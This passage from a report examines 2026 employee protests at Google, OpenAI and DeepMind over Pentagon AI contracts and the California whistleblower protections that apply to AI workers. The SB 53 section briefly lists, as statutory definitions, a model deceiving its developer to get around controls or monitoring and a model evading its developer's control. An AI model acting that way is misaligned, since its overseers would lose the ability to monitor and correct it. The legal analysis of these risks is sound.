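The letter was addressed to the leaders of Google and OpenAI and appeared in the last week of February, as Anthropic's deadline approached. The signers wrote that the Pentagon was asking both companies for what Anthropic had refused, and was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". A company might be willing to refuse if its competitors did too, but would not want to lose the business and face the government alone. The signers thought the Pentagon's strategy would work only while nobody knew where the others stood, so they made their position public.

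The signers asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Anthropic's limits ruled out the same two uses. The signers did not ask either company to leave defence work.

The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let people withhold their names. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March the total was close to 900. Alphabet has nearly 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signers were a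 small share of either workforce. They were probably a much larger share of the people who build the models, but nobody has published that figure.

Workers and organisers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies signed similar letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Turner's petition made much the same request to Dean inside Google.

OpenAI signed its contract on 27 February, days after the letter appeared. Managers had learned from the letter what employees at both companies wanted, but neither company could be sure from it that the other would hold out. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and some of its staff objected to the deal while some customers boycotted the company. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and on 2 March the company added its wording on surveillance. This is the clearest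 case in 2026 of a contract that improved after protest. Staff can claim only part of the credit, because customers and outside critics were pressing for the same thing.

### The brief in support of Anthropic

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, employees of its competitors asked the court in San Francisco for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a case share relevant knowledge. Filing one does not make them parties, and the judge decides how much weight to give their arguments.

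The brief had 37 signatories, who described themselves as "engineers, researchers, scientists, and other professionals" at Google and OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They signed in a personal capacity, and Dean was the best known. Turner says that the non-profit Protect Democracy put the brief together, that 18 of the signatures came from DeepMind, and that he was responsible for eight of those.

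The signers argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness, and that Anthropic's concerns about the technology were legitimate. They asked nothing of their own employers. Turner also sent memos urging Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf, arguing that the government could otherwise use the same threat against Google in later negotiations. Google did not file one, but Microsoft did.

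Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, but there is no sign that the employees' brief influenced her. Its effect on the Pentagon is better documented. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after protests. Some in the administration worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and later back out again. A former official told the newspaper that Google employees' signatures on the brief had added to these concerns.

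The reports rely on anonymous sources, but they are specific. They suggest that employees can have influence without persuading their managers, because a customer that expects a supplier's staff to revolt may look for another supplier. The Maven protest was still having this effect eight years later.

Even so, Google and the Pentagon signed less than six weeks after the article appeared, so the hesitation at most delayed the contract. It may even have worked against the employees, because a company with a reputation for backing out has a reason to accept permissive terms to prove it is reliable. Nobody has shown that Google reasoned this way, but its contract was weaker than OpenAI's.

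### The April letter to Pichai

On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that they came from DeepMind, the cloud division and other parts of the company, and included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) quotes a passage in which the signers wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, and that working so close to the technology gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses.

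This demand went much further than the two limits in the February letter. Google could not see what the military did with Gemini on a sealed network, so the only safeguard would be "trust us", as The Next Web summarised the argument. Staff therefore had little reason to rely on limits, and the signers concluded that Google had to refuse classified work altogether. But refusal would also have ruled out harmless classified work, such as translation or logistics.

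The letter came too late to affect the negotiations. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company described the deal as an amendment to its existing contract. People kept signing the letter, and in early May a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it had about a thousand signatures.

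Management replied with a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that, according to the same researcher, did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. Liguori, who was still at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded by encouraging staff to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said, in a remark IBTimes UK reprinted. The organisers promised to continue until Google drew "clear, enforceable lines".

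### The union drive at DeepMind in London

An employer that recognises a union agrees to bargain with it as the representative of a defined group of staff, whereas a letter from employees creates no obligation to negotiate. In Britain, the law can force an unwilling employer to recognise a union.

The London drive began well before the Pentagon contract. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, dates its start to February 2025, when Alphabet withdrew its pledge on weapons. Two employees told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that much of the early motivation came from the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. Staff joined the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and in the spring of 2026 its members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. On 5 May the CWU and a second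 union, Unite, wrote to management asking to represent about 1,000 staff jointly.

DeepMind fairly objected that its employees as a whole had not voted. The 98% figure covers only people who had already joined the union, so it is weak evidence of what their colleagues thought.

The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds. One employee, writing for ZNetwork, added a demand for assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

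A right of refusal would let someone decline a weapons project without resigning. It would be harder to use on Gemini itself, because an engineer who makes a general-purpose model better at reading images improves it for both hospitals and the Pentagon, and has no separate military project to refuse. In the campaign's planned "research strikes", participants would stop working on core products such as Gemini, which addresses this problem more directly.

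On 19 May management rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, the Communication Workers Union announced the next day in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). According to Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), the rules allow 20 working days for such talks, which the parties can extend, and the unions may go to the Central Arbitration Committee if the talks fail. The committee is a public body that can order a ballot and compel recognition.

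The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology workers, complained that management had left them to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesman, said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to opponents of the union as well as supporters. On 12 November the two unions applied to the committee, which has to decide whether they have enough support for a ballot. Earlier that month, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google had agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

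At the start of December the ballot still had no date. Steinhorn reported that 1,200 staff were covered and that the unions would win if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hoped that over half the staff would vote.

Winning recognition would not necessarily give the unions a say over military contracts. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's legal argument is that staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. In May, DeepMind had already described the request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Management is probably right about the law, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to add other subjects. A recognised union could still raise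 the Pentagon contract, but Google could lawfully decline to discuss it. A British ballot also would not give any rights to Google's staff in California.

### Whether employees have lost power since 2018

Current and former Google employees told Nolan in May that their leverage had eroded. The strongest evidence is that Google gave up an existing contract in 2018, but in 2026 signed a new one on the day more than 600 employees asked it not to, and conceded no binding limit on use.

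OpenAI's amendment, the Pentagon's hesitation over Google, and Google's withdrawal from the bid for a drone contract are evidence against this. The withdrawal is weak evidence of employee influence, because Turner links it to an ethics review and mentions no protest. The three cases suggest that employees could still delay a deal or improve its wording but could not stop one that management wanted.

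Why they could not is harder to establish. The most obvious difference is the number of people who protested. About 4,000 signed in 2018, and at most about a thousand signed the letter to Pichai, although Google is now far larger. But the shorter list may reflect less objection, less information or more fear. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune said some employees did not know the letter existed, because Google had said nothing internally about the deal. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven (not the Fortune reporter of the same surname), said organising had become harder since Google closed internal channels after the 2018 protest.

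She also blamed the labour market. After years of layoffs, technology workers have less bargaining power, and companies think AI may replace some of their engineers. This explanation is plausible for Google as a whole but less so for DeepMind. The London organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind has not had layoffs in years and that management worries about losing researchers, who are difficult to replace. If they are right, the staff who build Gemini had considerable bargaining power in April and still did not stop the contract. Perhaps they were not organised enough to use it. The organisers think so, and they want a union before automation makes researchers replaceable too.

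Government pressure is a simpler explanation. In 2018 Google could drop Maven and lose little more than the contract. By April 2026 its managers knew how much refusing had hurt Anthropic. Pressure would also explain why companies with very different workforces, from xAI to Microsoft, accepted much the same language. But Anthropic faced the most pressure and still refused, so the threat made refusal riskier without determining what each company did.

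Google's management had also changed its mind about defence before any ultimatum. It withdrew its pledge on weapons in February 2025, when Hassabis and his co-author cited global competition for leadership in AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its personnel that runs on Gemini, and in March 2026 Google supplied the department's workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work. The classified contract therefore extended Google's existing defence business, whereas Maven had been an early experiment that the company could easily abandon.

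Employees may have changed their minds too. The February signers objected to two uses but not to other defence work, and even Kalinowski, who resigned, thought AI had a place in national security. But the people who sign a letter are not a representative sample of the staff, and there is no published survey of what Google employees think of military work now or thought in 2018. The available evidence therefore cannot show whether employees' opinions have really changed or they are reluctant to sign.

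It is also impossible to rank the other explanations, because the labour market, the government's methods, the value of the contracts and management's own views all changed between 2018 and 2026, and there are only two episodes at Google to compare. The ultimatum cannot explain everything, because Google had reversed its policy a year earlier.

A union recognition ballot in London would be secret, so staff who are afraid to sign a letter could vote without being named. A high turnout in favour would suggest that the letters understated discontent, but it would be an imperfect measure of opinion about the Pentagon, since some people will vote with redundancies in mind.

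## California's general whistleblower law: reports of suspected violations of law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code prohibits employers in every industry from punishing an employee for telling certain people about something she reasonably believes to be illegal. Unlike a petition or a union ballot, such a report doesn't require the support of coworkers, and an employee who acts alone can still be protected.

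The legislature passed the section in 1984, long before companies sold language models to the Pentagon. Applying it to a military AI contract requires reasoning from cases about mistinted paint, a nightclub's unpaid wages and an Army helicopter range.

### Who has protection

The Labor Code defines an employee as any person employed by a public or private employer, and CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act*, a notice from a California state university, reproduces this wording. The protection doesn't depend on seniority or on whether reporting problems is part of someone's job, so a member of a compliance team has the same protection as an engineer who notices something by chance.

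The section does not protect independent contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* treats this as a serious omission, because AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate the safety of models and to attack them to find weaknesses. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is really an employee. Agency workers may have more protection, because the section also applies to a "client employer", generally a business that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor. Someone placed at Google by a staffing agency could therefore have a claim against Google itself.

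The section, as published by FindLaw, also protects some people who have reported nothing. An employer may not punish an employee because it believes she has made a report or is about to make one, or because a family member has made one. The protection for family members could matter a good deal in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. A new employer also may not punish an employee for a report she made in an earlier job.

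### Employees outside California

LawAI writes that the Labor Code's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose employment contracts are governed by California law. The place of work may matter more than the contract. California courts presume that a state statute does not apply to events outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, and section 1102.5 contains no wording that shows such intent.

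Turner worked in San Francisco, so the section would have covered him. It probably does not cover Liguori and her former colleagues at DeepMind in London, or Mayrhofer in Austria. They could argue that the retaliation took place in California because managers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View ordered it. No known ruling settles whether that argument works for staff abroad, and an employee would be unwise to rely on it.

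British law may protect the London staff better in one respect. Unlike section 1102.5, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects some reports of danger to a person's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law.

### What the employee must suspect

The report has to concern a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. This range is wide but leaves out contracts, company policies and codes of ethics. The text does not mention the Constitution or treaties either, so an engineer who thinks a surveillance programme is unconstitutional would do well to identify a statute too. One candidate is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which makes it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance without legal authority.

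Genocide and war crimes are also crimes under federal statutes, so Liguori at least accused Google of the kind of violation the law covers. It is less clear whether the law covers violations of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because a court might regard the directive as a department's internal instruction rather than a federal rule.

Judge Sanchez (2022), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explained in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* that the employee must have reasonably believed at the time that there was a violation. She does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Justice Liu (2023), writing for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, explained that the section does not protect someone who disbelieves her own accusation or whose belief is objectively unreasonable.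 An engineer needs facts to support her belief, but she need not know the law as a lawyer does. A log of requests to the model or an instruction from a manager would be a much better basis than general distrust of the Pentagon.

### Who may receive the report

An employee can report a suspected violation to a government or law enforcement agency, to anyone with authority over her, or to a colleague who has authority to investigate, discover or correct it. She can also give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing. For its first three decades, the section protected employees of private companies only if they went to the authorities. The legislature added internal reports in 2013.

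The superior who receives a report does not need the power to correct the violation. The trial judge in Killgore's case had read the section to require that power, but Sanchez rejected this reading because the words about investigating and correcting describe only the "other employee". An engineer at Google can therefore report a suspected violation to her immediate manager, even if that manager has no influence over defence contracts.

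The section also protects an employee who reports a violation to someone who already knows about it, which was the issue in the nightclub case. In 2014 a bartender in Orange County complained to the club's owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The trial court rejected her retaliation claim because she had complained to her employer rather than to a government agency. The Court of Appeal accepted that the section now covered internal reports, but held that she had not "disclosed" anything because the owner already knew about the unpaid wages. The Supreme Court disagreed. Liu reasoned that a wrongdoer is often well placed to correct the wrong, and that protecting only reports of new information would discourage colleagues from confirming each other's reports.

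The ruling matters to AI employees because the executives who negotiate a military contract already know what is in it. Without the ruling, the law might not have protected employees who reported a violation to those executives. Employees who report a violation that others have already reported also have the same protection as the first person to report it.

The law's list of recipients for protected reports does not include journalists, campaign groups or colleagues without authority. Google staff sent their April letter to Pichai, who has authority over them, but they asked him to refuse lawful work. Mayrhofer accused the government of violations, but in a farewell note to colleagues.

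The section also does not restrict employers from making rules on trade secrets or on legal and medical confidentiality, or from acting against employees who break those rules. Describing a suspected violation to a manager is therefore safer than sending technical documents to an outside agency.

### When the customer breaks the law

Most of the objections in 2026 concerned what the Pentagon might do with a model, not what OpenAI or Google would do. Section 1102.5 refers to "a violation" and does not require the employer to have committed it. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, which advises employers, accepts in *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) that the section protects reports concerning only a co-worker or a third party.

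The closest case involves Aaron Killgore, who worked for SpecPro, a company the Army Reserve had hired to assess the environmental effects of landing assault helicopters at a site in Texas. He learned that the Army had already flown training missions there for more than ten years. The Army's project leader, Laura Caballero, told the team to leave the earlier flights out of the assessment and to keep no written record of the issue. She also wanted the work finished in three months, although such assessments often took nine to eighteen months.

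Killgore said he told Caballero that the omission would violate federal environmental law. He raised the same concern with his own supervisor, who told him to "do what the client asked" and stressed that the company wanted the Army to renew its contract. On 22 June 2017, Caballero complained about Killgore at a meeting with the company's managers. Killgore's supervisor fired him that afternoon.

The trial judge threw out Killgore's claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of it. The court held that section 1102.5 covered both conversations. The supervisor had authority over Killgore, and Caballero worked for a government agency, so telling her was a report to the government even though she had given the order. The court also rejected the argument that no violation was possible until the Army signed the finished document, so an employee can report a violation that is still being prepared.

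On this reasoning, an engineer at an AI company could report the Pentagon's suspected violation to her manager or to the Pentagon officials who run the contract. The events in Killgore's case took place in Texas, which did not defeat the claim, so it should not matter much where the military uses the model.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent because a federal court was predicting how California's Supreme Court would read a state law, and state courts do not have to follow it. Liu did later cite it with approval on reports made to a wrongdoer. The decision also left the disputed facts to a jury, and Caballero did not remember Killgore raising the law at all. The biggest difference from an AI contract is that SpecPro was writing the allegedly unlawful document, while a company that supplies a general-purpose model is further removed from what its customer does. The section's wording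 still favours the employee, because its test is whether there was a violation, not how close the employer was to it.

### Disagreement with a lawful policy

The main gap in the law for people who object to military contracts is that it does not protect complaints that only dispute a company's policy choices, such as a decision to sell lawful services to the military. The nightclub case made this explicit. A lawyer appointed by the court to argue the other side warned that a broad reading would turn ordinary workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the requirement of reasonable cause already excludes complaints that amount to no more than a dispute about "policy choices", matters left to a manager's discretion or personal relations at work.

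In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School* (2005), the California Court of Appeal separately assessed four matters that Colleen Patten, a junior high school principal, had raised with her district. She had reported one teacher for peering into the girls' locker room and another for an off-colour remark to a pupil. After an assault on campus, she had asked for more staff to keep the school safe. She had also refused to sign blank forms that would have let the district move about $104,000 of spending onto a state grant, because she feared that this was illegal. The court held that only her objection about the grant could be whistleblowing. It treated the complaints about the teachers as internal personnel matters.

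The section did not protect Patten when she asked for safety staff, even though the danger to children was real and a pupil had already been hurt. A researcher who warns that a model will make mistakes when the military uses it to choose targets may also be unprotected.

An employee who reports a policy as unlawful keeps her protection even if she also thinks the policy is wrong. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), the trial judge had told the jury that debatable differences of opinion about policy are never disclosures. The Court of Appeal held that this was mistaken, since a policy can be both unwise and unlawful. If an employee reasonably believes that a policy breaks a statute, the section protects her report even if lawyers could disagree about whether it does. The court also held that her motives do not matter, so a pacifist who reports illegal surveillance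 has the same protection as a colleague who is enthusiastic about defence work.

In the same decision, the judges approved an instruction that only trying to find out whether a practice is legal is not a disclosure. The Supreme Court disapproved other parts of the decision in 2023, in particular its rule that reports of known facts are not protected, but it did not discuss this instruction. An engineer who only asks the legal department whether a contract is lawful may therefore be less protected than one who states what she suspects and why.

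### Three reports about a military contract

Suppose an engineer at an AI company monitors how government customers use its model. She sees requests that suggest an agency is searching Americans' intercepted messages without a court order, and she tells her manager. Section 1102.5 very probably protects her, because she has alleged a violation of a federal statute, she has evidence from her own work, and her manager has authority over her. She keeps that protection even if the agency had a secret order that made the searches lawful, as long as her belief was reasonable given what she knew.

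The answer could be different if the agency had bought the data from commercial brokers, because that practice might well be legal. It might still breach OpenAI's amended contract, but breaking a contract is not in itself a violation of a statute or regulation, so the engineer would need some other legal ground for her suspicion.

Whether employees have reasonable cause to believe the law was violated may also depend on the company. If Turner is right that Google's model runs on a sealed military network, Google's engineers cannot see how the Pentagon uses it and will rarely have enough facts to meet that standard. If the evidence is classified, federal secrecy law restricts whom they may tell.

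Section 1102.5 does not protect a researcher's complaint to her director that a weapons contract breaks the company's published AI principles. The statute covers reports to a supervisor, and she may be right about the contract, but the principles are a voluntary policy rather than a law.

Her position would be stronger if the broken promise were also legally binding. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. LawAI points out that breaching the framework, or making materially false statements about it, is a violation of law that any employee may report under section 1102.5. Few military contracts will raise that issue. A company that kept advertising a principle it had secretly abandoned might also be deceiving its customers, which consumer protection law forbids. In that case, the researcher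 would do better to base her report on the deception.

Finally, suppose a scientist tells her vice president that an "any lawful use" contract is reckless because the model is unreliable, officers will trust it too much and civilians will die. She does not claim that anyone is breaking the law, so Section 1102.5 does not protect her, even if events later prove her right. Most of what Kalinowski and Turner said about their employers falls into this category.

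Citing a statute would not be enough to protect the scientist's report, because she would still need reasonable grounds to think that someone was violating it. Evidence that officers were knowingly using the model to attack civilians would give her those grounds, since that would be a federal crime. According to LawAI, New York also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a colleague there might have a claim that she lacks.

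### Proving retaliation in court

If the company dismisses the engineer who reported the surveillance, she must first show that it took an adverse action against her. Dismissal qualifies, and lesser measures may too. The California Court of Appeal held that a jury could treat Patten's transfer to a much smaller school as an adverse action, even though her pay and formal duties would have stayed the same. An AI company that moved the engineer from its main model to a minor project could face a similar claim.

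The employee must then connect the employer's action to her report. Section 1102.6 sets the rules for doing so. The legislature added it in 2003, but many courts overlooked it for almost twenty years, until Justice Kruger's 2022 opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* settled that it applies.

Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint colours no customer had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and stopped the practice, but Lawson still reported to the same supervisor. Some months later PPG fired him for missing his performance targets.

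The trial judge applied a test from federal discrimination law, under which Lawson had to prove that poor performance was a pretext, that is, a false reason given to hide the real one. He could not, because he had often missed his sales targets, and he lost. The Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether that was the right test. It was not. Under section 1102.6, as Kruger explained, a lawsuit has two steps:

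1. The employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. She needs only a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not.
2. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a much higher standard, and means roughly that the claim is highly probable.

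An employee can succeed even if the employer's stated reason was genuine, because that reason and a retaliatory one can both contribute to the same decision. This matters in the AI industry, where companies reorganise often and can nearly always point to a change of priorities.

The engineer might show that her ratings fell right after the report, or produce a message in which her manager called her disloyal. She would also need evidence that whoever decided to dismiss her knew or suspected that she had made the report, which is harder to prove if she made it anonymously.

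The company might reply that it was cutting her whole team. A list of the posts to be cut, dated before her report, would be strong evidence, while a critical performance review written afterwards would be weak. The official jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), requires the employer to prove that it would have dismissed her "anyway at that time", so proving that it would have dismissed her eventually is not enough.

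PPG objected that this standard would let too many weak claims go to trial. Kruger replied that the legislature had chosen it, and that an employer with strong enough evidence can still win before trial. The court did not decide whether PPG had fired Lawson unlawfully. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) tells employers that the ruling makes these claims harder to defend against.

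### Remedies, and what SB 497 changed

An employee who wins can recover damages for losses caused by the retaliation. These could be large for an AI researcher who lost a high salary and unvested shares. The court can also order the employer to pay her reasonable legal fees, and the employer faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Retaliation is also a misdemeanour, and *Cal. Lab. Code § 1103* sets the maximum fine for a corporation at $5,000.

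LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre, and it is for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. If anything deters them, it will be the damages and the publicity of a trial.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), in force since January 2024, redirected the penalty from the state to the employee and changed two other sections of the Labor Code.

| Section | What it covers | What SB 497 changed |
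|---|---|---|
| 98.6 | Retaliation for using a range of Labor Code rights | A court presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the protected activity; the employer can rebut this |
| 1102.5 | Whistleblowing | The penalty of up to $10,000 goes to the employee, and any employer can owe it, not only corporations and limited liability companies |
| 1197.5 | Equal pay | The same 90-day presumption as in section 98.6 |

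The legislature did not put the 90-day presumption in section 1102.5, but lawyers often describe it as if it applied to all three sections, as the National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* does. Some of the confusion may come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023), an analysis of the bill, which stated that whistleblowers already had such a presumption, though the statute contains none.

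A whistleblower may be able to use the presumption through section 98.6, which also forbids retaliation for conduct protected by the chapter containing section 1102.5. She could therefore bring claims under both sections. If the company dismissed the engineer 60 days after her report, she would start her section 98.6 claim with a presumption that the report was the reason.

According to the committee, an employer can answer the presumption by producing evidence of a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason was a pretext. Under Lawson, whistleblowers do not bear that burden in claims under section 1102.5. A claim under that older section therefore remains more valuable, and the presumption would help most where an employee has little evidence beyond the timing.

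She can take her complaint to the state's Labor Commissioner, who investigates retaliation and can impose the penalty. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *RCI Penalty Assessment Final Statement of Reasons*, the Commissioner will generally start from the full $10,000, and the employer may argue for less. CalMatters' *Reduce retaliation against workers* reports that workers won just 9 of the 237 retaliation cases the office completed in 2021, and that 4,878 claims were waiting by April 2023. Those figures cover all kinds of workers and predate SB 497, so they are a poor guide to an AI engineer's chances today. She can also go to court without waiting for the Commissioner.

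## SB 53: protection for reporting catastrophic AI risks, and its exception for the federal government

Section 1102.5 does not protect a scientist who warns her vice president that a model is too unreliable to help choose targets, because she is reporting a danger rather than a violation of law. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It protects some employees of the largest AI developers who report a danger, even if nobody has broken the law. But the danger has to be catastrophic, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

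The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect employees who speak up about those risks.

### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. The law places extra duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

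Developers seldom publish how much computing they use, so outsiders have to estimate. In January 2026 LawAI identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. That count is out of date. Google and Anthropic have revenues far above $500 million, and the leading models they released in 2026 have almost certainly passed the computing threshold, which California legislators had already used in a 2024 bill. xAI is probably large too, because the law adds the revenue of companies under common control and Elon Musk also controls SpaceX. So all four companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 are very likely large frontier developers now. The state still has some room to decide which companies qualify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats this as one of the open questions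 in putting the law into practice.

A company that only builds on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer. An engineer at a defence contractor that connects Gemini to a targeting system would have to rely on section 1102.5.

### Which employees it covers

The strongest protection goes to a covered employee. Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines her as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

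1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

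A court could read "responsible for" widely or narrowly. As LawAI points out, everyone who works on information security helps to prevent the theft of weights, so a wide reading would cover a large share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks. Turner, who did safety research at DeepMind, might have qualified under the wide reading, but Kalinowski, who led a robotics team, probably would not have.

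Coverage doesn't depend on rank, so a junior tester of dangerous capabilities qualifies even though a vice president for sales does not. Like section 1102.5, SB 53 excludes contractors. It also excludes board members and the staff of outside testing firms.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things:

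- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a danger to people's health or safety that is both specific and substantial and that stems from a catastrophic risk, so a purely financial disaster might not be enough, even above $1 billion. SB 53's Labor Code provisions apply to any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), not only to those above the computing threshold used in the rest of the law. A covered employee at OpenAI could therefore report such a danger from one of its smaller models.

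A covered employee does not have to wait until someone is hurt before reporting a danger. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that the law protects most warnings only after harm has occurred, but that seems to be a misreading. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the law do involve actual harm. However, the list determines which employees are covered, while the protection extends to dangers that have not yet caused harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he thought employees could report "before or after", and the text supports his reading.

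### How a report works

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that "Attorney General" could mean California's or the nation's. Other provisions suggest that it means California's, and an employee could report to the U.S. Attorney General anyway, as a federal authority. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and LawAI is also unsure.

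Covered employees may also use the state Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, notes that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. California's public records law does not apply to these reports. But the Attorney General may forward them, which could include complaints about military models, to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to national security.

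Section 1107.1 (also on FindLaw) forbids a frontier developer to adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them once a year and getting an acknowledgement. A company that chooses to write has to decide which employees are covered, so an employee who has received a letter would have good evidence that her employer thought she was covered.

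A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. LawAI found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then dismissed her. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report.

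The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. A covered employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that might suspend her dismissal while the case continues. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter other covered employees from speaking out. The order stays in force during an appeal. A quick order could be worth more to a researcher whose shares vest monthly than damages several years later.

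An employee who wins a lawsuit under the act can recover her legal fees. Luskin criticises the act for not mentioning back pay or compensatory damages. However, Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, assumes covered employees can sue for damages.

### Two tiers of protection

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact and confirms that employees who are not covered may use it to report violations of SB 53. Any employee of a frontier developer can therefore report that the company has broken SB 53, but only a covered employee can report a danger when no law has been broken.

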